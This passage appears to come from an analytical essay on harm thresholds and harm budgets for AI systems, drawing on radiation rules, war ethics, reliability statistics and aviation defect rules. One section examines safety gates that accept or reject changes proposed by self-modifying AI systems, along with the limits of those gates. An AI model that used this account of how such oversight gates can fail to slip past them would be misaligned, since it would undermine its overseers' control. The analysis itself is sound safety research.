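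The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to requiring drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road to also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to protect workers and the public. WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports the NRC's answer that companies have other reasons to keep doses low, since work in higher-radiation areas is slower and costs more. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the proposed rule could take effect early in 2027.

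Lyman's objection is hard to dismiss as long as the NRC assumes that small doses carry small risks. On that assumption, a dose below the limit does needless harm if a company could cheaply avoid it. The agency's complaint about cost is fair, because it found that companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than the agency's own valuation justifies. That is a reason to set a clear price for avoiding radiation while keeping the duty to reduce it. A cap on an AI system's total harm would have the same weakness as a dose limit without that duty, because an operator could use up the allowance even if half of the injuries were easy to prevent.

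The argument from permission doesn't support a gradually falling threshold either. Using up half of an allowance doesn't make the other half less legitimate. When the allowance runs out, the operator should stop and ask for more, and the regulator can decide using what it has learned in the meantime. A dose limit also applies to each worker rather than to the power station, so when one worker reaches it, a colleague takes over and the reactor keeps running.

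### The sunk-harm objection

One view is that regulators should disregard past injuries and weigh only future harm against future benefit, because switching off a system can't undo the injuries it has caused. A company should likewise disregard money it can't recover. Suppose software has injured 50 people, and next year it will injure 20 but prevent 60 other injuries. Withdrawing it would not help the 50 and would result in 40 more injuries next year.

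The problem is familiar from the ethics of war. In *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, Uzan (2020) describes how an army may be close to a just goal when it has already caused as much harm as the goal seemed to justify. Lazar describes two opposing answers. According to the Quota View, a goal justifies at most a fixed total of harm. According to the Prospective View, only future harm counts, though past harm may show that the forecasts were too optimistic.

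The trolley case is a problem for both views. Suppose that saving five people justifies at most one expected death, and that pulling the lever has already sent the trolley round the loop once and killed someone. The Quota View forbids another pull, even if the next person on the loop would lose only a finger. The Prospective View allows repeated pulls at the original odds, however many people die. Lazar proposes a Discount View, on which the reasons to save the five weaken with each death but never fall below a minimum, because five lives are always worth something.

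Whether the Discount View justifies a threshold that falls with H depends on who benefits. Lazar argues that the five have already had a fair chance of rescue, and that after enough deaths others will have given up more for them than they could ever give in return. Both points apply to those particular five people, so if five strangers take their place, Lazar thinks the case for pulling the lever is as strong as it was at first. He adds that governments can more often disregard sunk harm in long-term policies, such as environmental ones, where the population changes. The population of patients or passengers who use an AI system changes even faster.

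The cases also differ in what accompanies the deaths. Each death on the loop achieves nothing, because the five are still in danger, whereas a driving system that has killed 50 people in 10 billion miles has also carried its passengers that far. Those deaths occurred in providing benefits that people have already received, so they don't weaken the case for carrying the next passenger.

The objection doesn't refute the evidential argument, because past harm still helps to predict future harm. It also doesn't refute the argument from growing damage, because an earlier dose can make the next one more harmful. It does refute the fairness argument where the people at risk keep changing, as with most patients and road users, but not where one person bears the risk repeatedly. The argument from permission still holds, since an operator can't extend its own allowance by pointing out that stopping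 would be wasteful. But the objection does apply to a regulator deciding whether to extend the allowance, who should look at future harm and benefit.

Psychological evidence is another reason not to leave that decision to the operator. In experiments with 1,592 people, Meyers, Fugelsang and colleagues (2019) found that people were more willing to continue a futile, immoral action if they had already sunk costs into it. A company that has already caused harm for the sake of a product may be a poor judge of whether to continue.

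### Whether a safe record should relax the threshold

A good record should lower the estimate of a system's harm rate, just as a bad record raises it. With the same starting belief as before, 20 million uses without harm bring the expected rate down to 1/21, or about 0.05, per million uses. The threshold again stays the same, because five years without an injury don't make the next one more acceptable. But a good record can justify relaxing precautions adopted because of uncertainty, such as a margin of safety or a doctor's review of every prescription.

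Engineers make a similar argument when they call a component "proven in use", meaning that its service record is good enough to replace some of the usual evidence about its design and testing. The record must be long, and the component and its conditions of use must not have changed much.

For rare harms, the record must be very long. An automated car would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the American average of one per 74 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns machine-learning components, adds that failure rates can depend on the environment. Driving 222 million miles without a death in sunny weather would therefore be weak evidence of safety in snow.

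Statistical confidence of this kind measures how severe a test those miles would have been for an unsafe car, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It doesn't give the probability that the car is safe. Calculating that requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is. The prior in the earlier example had a shape of 1 and an exposure of 1 million. When the data include few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the answer.

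Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor start from a single statement they can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if they can't defend a probability for every possible rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes how the method considers every prior that fits the assessor's statements and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

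This caution has surprising consequences when test results may not be independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that if an assessor isn't confident enough in the software beforehand, a long run of successes will eventually reduce confidence, which makes testing futile. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one.

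Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 80% sure that a system is good, meaning that it fails at random once in 10,000 runs. If it is bad, it fails in 10% of conditions, but every test happens to repeat the same conditions, so it passes all the tests or none. After 100 passes, the assessor should be 81% sure that the system is good. That falls to 62% after 10,000 passes, because a good system would probably have failed by then, and to 3% after 50,000. A few scattered failures would have shown that the tests weren't all alike.

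Perfect records are therefore suspicious when testers can't show that the conditions varied. But failures still count against an operator in most cases. Salako and Zhao find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim of reliability.

Conservative methods can also help assessors decide how much a safe record should count after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle moves to a new setting where 9% of situations are difficult, down from 14%. The assessor starts 80% confident in the vehicle and 90% confident that it will do no worse in the new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and no earlier record, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and more would add very little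 because the initial beliefs impose a ceiling. The old record can therefore still count after an update or a move to a new city, but extending it can't remove doubt about whether it still applies.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how to use such results during a launch, through a method Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with a small deployment, uses its safe record so far to calculate a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period, and expands the deployment as that bound improves. Few people are exposed while the evidence is weak, and the acceptable rate of harm never has to rise.

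### When the system becomes less reliable

A system's true harm rate can also change during use. Fraudsters change their methods, or a hospital buys a new scanner, and a risk score that used to mean a 1% chance of error now means 2%. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study how a gate should respond to such "reliability drift". Their gate passes cases above its cut-off to human reviewers, who take time, so every case sent to them can delay others. The best policy is to send a case to a human whenever

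expected cost of the software's error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay

Drift raises the left side, which favours a lower cut-off and more human review. It may also raise the right side, because the operator expects a busier queue and has more reason to save the reviewers' time for the worst cases. Wang and Rachev prove that the best cut-off never rises as reliability worsens if the smallest amount that drift adds to the cost of automating any case is at least as large as the most it can add to the cost of delay.

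This condition is hard to meet. In the paper's simulation, the expected cost of an error is 50s² in normal conditions and 100s² during drift, where s is the risk score. Drift adds nothing to this cost when the score is 0, so the condition holds only if drift never raises the cost of delay. That seems unlikely when drift creates more work for reviewers. The cut-off still fell during drift in the simulation, which suggests that the conclusion often holds even when the condition doesn't.

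The simulation compared three ways of setting the cut-off for a content-moderation service:

| Cut-off | Average total cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Compared with a fixed cut-off, responding to drift nearly halved severe errors but cut the total cost by less than 4%. The fixed cut-off was a weak baseline because it left its five reviewers idle most of the time. The paper also overstates the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, when five reviewers who each handle 1.2 can handle 6. The model assumes that reviewers never make errors and that the operator notices drift immediately.

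In this model, the gate setting falls but the acceptable harm threshold does not. Wang and Rachev also consider an organisation with a fixed tolerance for the expected cost of automated errors. It has to automate fewer cases during drift to stay within that tolerance. Once engineers fix the software, the cut-off can go back up. A threshold tied to cumulative harm could never recover this way, because H doesn't fall when the software improves.

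Reviewer capacity limits how much such a gate can help. Suppose staying within the tolerance requires human review of 3 cases a minute in normal conditions and 8 during drift. If drift is present 20% of the time, the average is 4 a minute, and reviewers who can handle 6 will catch up between episodes. If it is present 70% of the time, the average is 6.5, and the queue grows without limit unless the operator lets unsafe cases through. Wang and Rachev prove that no cut-off can avoid both outcomes, so the operator has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

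## Thresholds that decay exponentially

An exponential-decay threshold shrinks by a constant proportion for each added unit of harm or of use. With plausible settings, a threshold that counts harm lets a system cause about 36 serious harms over 100 million uses, while one that counts use shuts down a much safer system before it has hurt anyone. The arguments for lowering tolerance as harm accumulates hold only in some cases, such as when the same person keeps bearing the risk, and even then a regulator has to choose a formula.

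### Three formulas with one name

If the threshold decays with cumulative harm,

τ = τ_d × e^(−kH)

where τ_d is the starting threshold for the domain and k sets the speed of the decay. The easiest way to choose k is to decide how much harm should halve the tolerance. If the answer is 5 weighted harms, k = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139. A threshold of 10 per million then falls to 5 per million after 5 harms and to 2.5 after 10. With the weights used earlier, 5 harms could mean 5 deaths or 50 serious injuries.

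If the threshold decays with exposure,

τ = τ_d × e^(−λn)

and λ follows from the number of uses that halves the tolerance. (It has nothing to do with the harm penalty of the same name in the drug-dosing study.) For halving every million uses, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693, per million. The threshold falls from 10 to 5 per million after the first million uses. After 10 million it is about 0.01 per million, even if the system has never hurt anyone.

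In a threshold with fading memory, the weight of each past harm decays exponentially with use. The threshold is τ_d × e^(−kM), where M is remembered harm, the sum of past harms at their current weights. If the weight halves every million uses, a death counts as 1 when it happens, 0.5 after a million uses and 0.25 after two million. The threshold tightens after an injury and then loosens as use continues. This could suit an operator who keeps replacing the software, because old injuries are weak evidence about the current version.

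### How much harm each formula allows

To compare the formulas, suppose a system always runs exactly at its limit, so that harm accumulates at the rate τ. Under decay in harm, this means

dH/dn = τ_d × e^(−kH)

Moving the H terms to one side gives e^(kH) dH = τ_d dn. Integrating from zero gives (e^(kH) − 1)/k = τ_d × n, and therefore

H = (1/k) × ln(1 + kτ_d × n)

The logarithm grows more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit. With k at 0.139, each tenfold increase in use eventually adds about 17 harms, so the system can reach any total with enough use.

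Decay in exposure does have a ceiling. Adding up the shrinking limit gives

H = (τ_d/λ) × (1 − e^(−λn))

which can't exceed τ_d/λ, or 14.4 harms in the example.

A threshold can also shrink in proportion to what is left of a harm budget, B:

τ = (τ_d/B) × (B − H)

When half the budget is gone, the threshold is half its starting value. If a system runs exactly at its limit, total harm is B × (1 − e^(−τ_d × n/B)), which approaches B but never passes it, and the threshold decays exponentially with exposure at rate λ = τ_d/B. For a safer system, the threshold decays more slowly than this, because the remaining budget shrinks only when harm occurs.

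The table shows the total harm each rule allows with a starting threshold of 10 per million, a budget of 20 and the half-values above:

| Rule | 1 million uses | 10 million uses | 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Decay in harm | 6.3 | 19.5 | 35.6 |
| Decay in exposure | 7.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Remaining budget | 7.9 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Fading memory | 6.8 | 46 | 430 |

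After a million uses, the decaying rules allow similar numbers of harms. By 100 million uses, the strictest allows 14 and the loosest, fading memory, allows 430. Fading memory's limit settles at about 4.3 harms per million uses, where the operator forgets old harms as fast as new ones occur. In the long run, the rule therefore acts as a fixed threshold at that rate, which a regulator could have set directly.

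A threshold that decays with accumulated harm also favours small fleets. One operator with 100 million uses is allowed about 36 harms, while ten operators with 10 million uses each are allowed about 195 in total.

### Systems that don't improve

A system that runs exactly at a falling limit has to become safer all the time. A system whose harm rate stays the same will eventually fail a limit that keeps falling. The next table shows when that happens for a system that causes 2 harms per million uses and for one that is twenty times as safe:

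| Rule | At 2 harms per million | At 0.1 harms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Decay in harm | 5.8 million uses, 11.6 harms | 332 million uses, 33 harms |
| Decay in exposure | 2.3 million uses, 4.6 harms | 6.6 million uses, 0.7 harms |
| Remaining budget | 8 million uses, 16 harms | 198 million uses, 19.8 harms |
| Fading memory | Never | Never |

A threshold that decays with exposure is unfair to the safer system. It stops that system after less than three times as much use as the less safe one, when there is about an even chance that nobody has been harmed. The rule effectively requires every operator to halve its harm rate with each million uses, forever. That could work as a timetable for improvement for a few rounds, but no real system can keep halving its harm rate indefinitely.

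Thresholds that decay with accumulated harm or depend on the remaining budget are more sensible, since the safer system lasts much longer under both. But both still eventually stop it, and by then it has caused more total harm than the less safe system because more people have used it.

### Whole harms instead of averages

The formulas treat harm as continuous, but deaths and injuries come in whole numbers. A threshold that decays with accumulated harm therefore falls in steps, by about 13% for each harm with a weight of 1. This barely changes the averages. After a million uses, the true expected total harm is between 6.3 and 6.6.

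Actual harms can still exceed these ceilings. The 14.4 harms under decay in exposure are an expected total, and a system running exactly at that limit has about a 6% chance of causing more than 20. The remaining-budget rule stops the system when the count reaches 20, but the total can pass 20 if a single event causes several harms. For example, if 19 people have died and the next crash kills three, the total is 22.

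Rare disasters also expose a flaw in letting accumulated harm decay. Suppose the system that causes 2 harms per million is new, and one accident kills 12 people. The limit drops from 10 to about 1.9 per million, so the system has to stop. If accumulated harm decays with use, it stays constant while the system is stopped, so the system can never restart. If it decays with calendar time, the system restarts soon afterwards, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

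### Gates for systems that change themselves

Research from 2026 applies similar arithmetic to AI systems that modify themselves, for example by adjusting their own parameters. The system proposes a change, and a safety gate accepts or rejects it. The gate's error allowance, meaning the chance that it accepts an unsafe change, has to shrink.

A constant allowance doesn't work for a system that keeps changing. If a gate accepts 1 in 1,000 unsafe changes, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63% after 1,000 unsafe proposals and over 99.99% after 10,000. To keep the total risk bounded, the allowances must shrink fast enough that their sum over all future proposals is finite. Allowances of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, in any unit, have an infinite sum, while 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64. An exponential schedule also has a finite sum, but it shrinks far faster than necessary.

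A gate could meet this condition by rejecting everything. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) therefore adds a second condition, that the probabilities of accepting safe changes must sum to infinity. Otherwise the system will eventually stop improving.

### The claimed impossibility

Scrivens argues that a gate based on a classifier can't meet both conditions if its error allowance shrinks as a power of n, such as 1/n². The classifier looks at some features of a proposed change and predicts whether it is safe. Safe and unsafe changes can look alike, so a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes also accepts fewer safe ones. At each step,

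chance of accepting a safe change ≤ C × (error allowance)^β

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is less than 1. If the allowance shrinks as 1/n², the right-hand side shrinks as 1/n^(2β). That has a finite sum whenever β is above one half, and the proof shows that such a β exists if the overlap is large enough. The useful changes then run out.

In the paper's main example, safe and unsafe changes have scores on two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier accepts about 9% of safe changes if it may accept 1 in 100 unsafe ones, and about 0.009% if it may accept only 1 in a million. Scrivens calculates that a total allowance of 1, spread evenly, yields at most about 9 useful changes from 100 proposals and 87 from a million. Under the same assumptions, an allowance that halves with each proposal would yield fewer than three useful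 changes, however long the system ran.

This result shows that progress becomes extremely slow in practice, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. The ceiling rises from 9 to 87 as the number of proposals grows, and it keeps rising without limit, though very slowly. Scrivens also acknowledges that some schedules with a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), may allow both conditions to hold.

The proof assumes that any change the gate classifies as safe has some chance of being unsafe, that the mix of proposals does not drift over time, and that parameters vary continuously. The paper lists exceptions, including changes that the gate can separate perfectly into safe and unsafe, systems with a fixed set of possible settings, and deployments with about 100 proposals or fewer and a generous allowance. Engineers can also avoid the problem by restricting changes to a region they have already verified.

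Scrivens's alternative to a classifier is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 0.3 metres from every obstacle, and a change of one unit in the parameters can shift the robot's path by at most 10 metres. Any change smaller than 0.03 units is then safe in the tested scenarios. The safe region is a ball around the current parameters, so the gate only has to measure how far the new parameters are from the current ones.

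The ball is itself a rule that accepts or rejects a change based on the change's parameters. The theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, so the assumption of overlap fails inside it. Whether the theorem applies to a gate therefore depends on whether the gate can find a region free of unsafe changes, and a well-designed classifier might also find one.

### What the experiments tested

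In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tried 18 classifier configurations on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles, and none met both conditions. One classifier, retrained every 50 steps, stopped accepting anything after step 42. Another fit its training examples perfectly, yet its error rates still added up to at least 52 during the test.

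These failures don't test the theorem, because the classifiers mostly ran at roughly constant error rates, which sum to infinity. To test it, Scrivens would have had to steadily lower each gate's error threshold and count how many useful changes still passed. The experiments do show that ordinary classifiers made many mistakes on this task.

The ball accepted no unsafe changes in the basic robot experiment, but its test was easier than the classifiers' because the proposed changes were about 30 times smaller. At the classifiers' scale, the ball would have accepted fewer than one proposal in a million. A chain of balls can cover more distance because engineers recheck the system at the edge of each ball and start a new one there.

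The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the numbers it is based on. In a harder test with a simulated robot arm, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A proof that a model stays close to a safe version is of little use if the safety check is too weak to recognise an unsafe one. Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model passed all 42 checks when the safety check consisted of 10 prompts, but with 50 prompts it failed 20 of 49 and ended the experiment in a state that the check classed as unsafe.

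### Dividing a fixed error allowance

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from data, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The operator chooses a total allowance δ, such as 5%, for the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides it among the tests. If each test is valid given everything that came before, that chance is at most δ.

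For an unlimited number of attempts, the allowance for attempt j can be δ/[j(j + 1)]. These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1/[j(j + 1)] equals 1/j − 1/(j + 1) and all the later terms cancel. Another option is 6δ/(π²j²). If the operator knows that there will be at most 40 attempts, it can use δ/(jS), where S is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40, or about 4.28. The table compares these with equal shares and with exponential decay for a total of 5%:

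| Share for attempt j | 1st attempt | 10th attempt | 40th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/[j(j + 1)] | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.003% |
| 6δ/(π²j²) | 3.0% | 0.030% | 0.002% |
| δ/(jS), for 40 attempts | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Equal, for 40 attempts | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Halving each time | 2.5% | 0.005% | 1 in 22 trillion |

The threshold decays with exposure rather than with accumulated harm, because each test uses up its share whether or not the gate accepts the change. A restart must not reset the count of tests.

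Smaller shares require more evidence, and how much more depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose performance scores run from 0 to 1 and a change truly adds 0.1. Under the j(j + 1) rule, a formula in the paper shows that an 80% chance of accepting the change requires about 2,000 comparisons on the first attempt, 3,300 on the tenth and 5,800 on the thousandth. If the allowance halved each time, the thousandth attempt would require about 153,000.

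If the amount of evidence can't grow, the test rejects more useful changes as the error allowance shrinks. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations, the test accepts a small improvement 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% allowance but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's share. They also show that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test's evidence can favour a change, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. This resembles Scrivens's result and suggests that collecting more evidence as the allowance shrinks could avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon's 2021 study of medical software updates with identifying how approvals become harder as the error allowance runs out.

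The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the method is worth the extra comparisons it needs. In 2,000 simulated runs, a system tuned a numerical solver over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that passed a quick screening, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one that wasn't an improvement. No run using the Statistical Gödel Machine did so, and final performance was slightly better, but the method used almost nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that gave every test the same 5% error allowance also made no errors and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

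In a second set of simulations, the shrinking allowance cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were cases of accepting changes that had no effect, and the system performed worse because it also rejected more of the useful changes. For safety, the total allowance should cover harmful changes, not merely useless ones.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate, TRUST, that comes closer to the remaining-budget threshold. TRUST uses a fraction of the remaining error budget in each round. At a constant 10%, for example, about 35% of the budget would be left after ten rounds. By default, TRUST aims to spread the budget evenly over a known number of rounds, and a language model raises or lowers the fraction according to how promising the update looks. In tests with language-model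 agents, an average of 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any apparent gain.

TRUST limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts, not the chance of accepting any, so the number it allows grows with each accepted update. A company that accepted 1,000 updates with a 5% limit could expect up to 50 bad ones. That may be reasonable for an agent that answers trivia questions. It would be a poor rule for a car, because good updates don't make up for one that kills a pedestrian. TRUST also doesn't count losses below a tolerance set by the operator as bad, so many small losses could add up.

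### Whether anyone has calibrated the decay

No published exponential-decay threshold for AI harm appears to have been calibrated on data. The closest example is in *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, such as one that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. The threshold is fixed, but a risk index rises exponentially with the number of prompts the agent has recently sent. The index also rises if the person responds slowly, refuses or gives up, and if trust in the agent has declined. When the index reaches 0.6, the agent has to switch to a safer course, and at a higher level it hands over to a human.

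Raising an index against a fixed threshold has the same effect as lowering the threshold against a fixed index. By default, the index grows by a factor of e^(0.15) per prompt, so the tolerance for signs of trouble halves every 4.6 prompts. In life-critical uses, the exponent is 0.25 and the tolerance halves every 2.8 prompts. The formula counts prompts rather than harms, and its justification is a psychological theory that repeated interruptions annoy people more and more.

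Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these values as defaults and tested them on simulated data. They report that the exponential version detected problems after 6.0 steps on average, compared with 8.5 for a linear version that adds 0.2 per event. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas. If both versions start at 0.1 and the 0.2 is added to the same quantity, the linear version is higher for the first 26 events and should detect problems sooner.

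Other published rules for tightening a limit don't use an exponential at all. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the limit on an action's predicted safety cost in a straight line once an index, ρ, rises above 1:

τ = τ_0 − λ × max(0, ρ − 1)

The limit returns to its starting value, τ_0, when ρ falls back to 1. Unlike a limit that decays exponentially, one that falls linearly reaches zero. With τ_0 = 1 and λ = 0.5, it reaches zero at ρ = 3. The system then has to use a cautious fallback if every available action is predicted to cause some harm.

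Even the starting threshold often lacks data. Anterola and colleagues say the next task for their method is to replace their assumptions about cyberattacks with estimates calibrated on past attacks. Until a domain has such estimates, precise values of k or λ would add little.

Better data wouldn't settle the value of the decay rate k, because past injuries should change the estimate of future harm, not the threshold. Choosing k is therefore a judgement about how much harm to permit in total. A regulator can express that judgement more clearly as a harm budget than as a decay rate, especially since a threshold that decays as harm accumulates never caps the total.

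## Harm budgets

A harm budget caps the harm, or expected harm, that a system may cause over a stated period. Aviation regulators already use such budgets to decide how long airliners with a known defect may keep flying. In 2026 several researchers proposed them for software agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as placing orders or deleting files.

### The parts of a budget

Suppose a hospital group allows its dosing software 12 weighted harms a year, counting each death as 1 and each serious injury as 0.1. After 3 deaths and 20 serious injuries, 7 weighted harms remain in the budget. If the budget runs out before it renews on 1 January, a pharmacist has to check every dose for the rest of the year. A plain budget like this changes nothing until it runs out, but the group could also tighten the software's limits gradually as the budget shrinks, as the remaining-budget formula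 does.

If the budget renews on a fixed date, the software could cause 12 harms in late December and another 12 in early January without breaking the rule. Applying the limit to a rolling total over the previous twelve months prevents this.

A shorter budget period limits sudden bursts of harm but makes the software more likely to exceed the limit by chance. Suppose the software causes one death every two months on average. With a limit of 12 deaths a year, it has less than a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in a given year. With a limit of one death a month, which adds up to the same total, it has about a 68% chance of exceeding the limit in at least one month of the year.

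What happens when a harm budget runs out matters as much as the size of the budget. If a hospital switches off its medication software and its pharmacists can check only half of the doses, the other patients have to wait, and some of them will come to harm. If the software makes fewer dangerous errors than the pharmacists do, switching it off increases harm even when every patient gets a dose on time.

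### Charging before or after the harm

The dosing budget counts realised harm, meaning deaths and injuries that have happened. A budget can instead count the expected harm of each action before it is taken. If a dose has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient, it adds 0.0001 expected deaths to the total. After 50,000 such doses, the total is 5 expected deaths, regardless of how many patients have died.

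Deducting an action's estimated harm from the budget in advance lets a gate block the action before it causes harm. But an operator who underestimates the danger will exceed the budget without knowing it. Counting harm after it occurs avoids this problem but can't prevent the harm being counted.

The delay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 500 people. Its expected harm is 0.5 deaths a year, which a budget for expected harm can count from the start. A budget for realised harm would almost certainly remain unused until the accident, so no gate based on it could act in time.

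An operator can use both methods by deducting estimated harm from the budget in advance, then correcting the balance with the count of actual harm. If the estimates total 5 deaths and 9 occur, there is good reason to re-examine the estimates. This doesn't prove them wrong, because a count that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if they were correct.

### How long an aircraft may fly with a defect

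Engineers sometimes discover a dangerous defect in an aircraft type already in service. Grounding every aircraft until someone fixes it would be safest, but it would strand passengers, sometimes over a very small risk. The European guidance on correcting defects, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), therefore gives each aircraft a budget of expected harm.

The guidance starts from the familiar limit of one catastrophic accident per 10 million flight hours for all technical causes together. Over a life of 60,000 hours, an aircraft at this limit has a 0.006 chance of such an accident. The guidance sets aside a quarter of that, 0.0015, for defects that come to light in service. It assumes ten periods of flying with a defect during the aircraft's life, so each period gets a tenth of the allowance, which is 0.00015 or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The time allowed for a repair follows by division:

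time allowed = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ / added risk per flight hour

| Added risk of a catastrophe per flight hour | Flying time allowed | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 1,500 hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 150 hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 15 hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, these times amount to six months, less than three weeks and less than two days.

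All three rows use the same amount of the budget, but passengers don't face the same risk in each. Someone who boards during the 15 hours at 10⁻⁵ faces a hundred times the normal limit for technical causes. The guidance therefore recommends grounding the aircraft when the risk exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, except for specially authorised flights back to base without passengers.

The figure of ten periods, like the assumption of 100 failure conditions in aircraft certification, is used to divide a total risk budget into fixed allowances. It has the same weakness, because the allowance for each defect doesn't shrink as defects accumulate. An aircraft that goes through 20 such periods can therefore use twice the budget.

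The budget also applies to each aircraft separately, so the expected number of accidents grows with the fleet. It would allow a single defect to cause 0.015 expected accidents in a fleet of 100 aircraft and 0.15 in a fleet of 1,000, but for large fleets the guidance limits the total to 0.1 per defect.

### The FAA's fleet-risk method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with the fleet instead of the individual aircraft. Its engineers estimate how many fatal accidents a defect will cause over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody has to fix it. The draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for defects that occur at a constant rate:

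fleet risk = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR

F is how often the defect occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days. CP is the chance that the defect leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash landing. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the average share of people aboard who die in such an outcome. The result is in "weighted events". A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills half counts as 0.5.

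Suppose a part fails once per 100,000 flight hours in a fleet of 500 aircraft, each of which flies 8 hours a day. One failure in 100 leads to a crash landing, which kills half of the people aboard on average. The fleet risk is then

0.00001 × 8 × 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0002 weighted events per day

Over 20 years this adds up to 1.46, which is 73 times the FAA's guideline of 0.02, so the FAA would normally order a repair of the defect.

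The guideline then also serves as a budget for the time until the repair is complete. At 0.0002 a day, the fleet accumulates 0.02 weighted events of expected harm in 100 days. The FAA handbook describes this as a maximum, not a target, and says operators should correct the defect as soon as reasonably practical. But the budget starts only when a review board decides that the defect needs mandatory correction. If the investigation before that decision takes six months, the budget leaves out about 0.036 weighted events of expected harm.

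The draft limits aircraft that hold 150 people or more to 3 expected deaths, and smaller aircraft to 0.02 weighted events. The two limits are equal at 150 people, and above or below that size the rule applies the stricter one. On an aircraft with 300 people, 3 deaths equal 0.01 weighted events, and on one with 50 people, 0.02 weighted events equal 1 death.

A fixed total for the fleet is lenient towards small fleets, because each aircraft in a fleet of 5 may carry a hundred times as much risk as each in a fleet of 500. A separate guideline therefore limits a passenger's risk of death to 1 in 10 million per flight hour. In the example that risk is 1 in 20 million, so the problem exceeds only the fleet guideline. During the repair period, the FAA considers urgent action once a passenger's risk exceeds 1 in a million per flight hour. Above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft shouldn't carry commercial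 passengers even briefly.

The draft also contains a real example of tolerance falling after harm. If the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, the initial budget drops to a third (0.0067 weighted events, or 1 expected death). The example fleet would then be allowed 33 days instead of 100. A crash already shortens the time allowed by raising the estimate of the defect's danger, so the smaller budget makes most sense as a margin of safety, because engineers who misunderstood the defect before the crash may also get their next estimate wrong.

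### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. Its flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and the fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December the FAA projected that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

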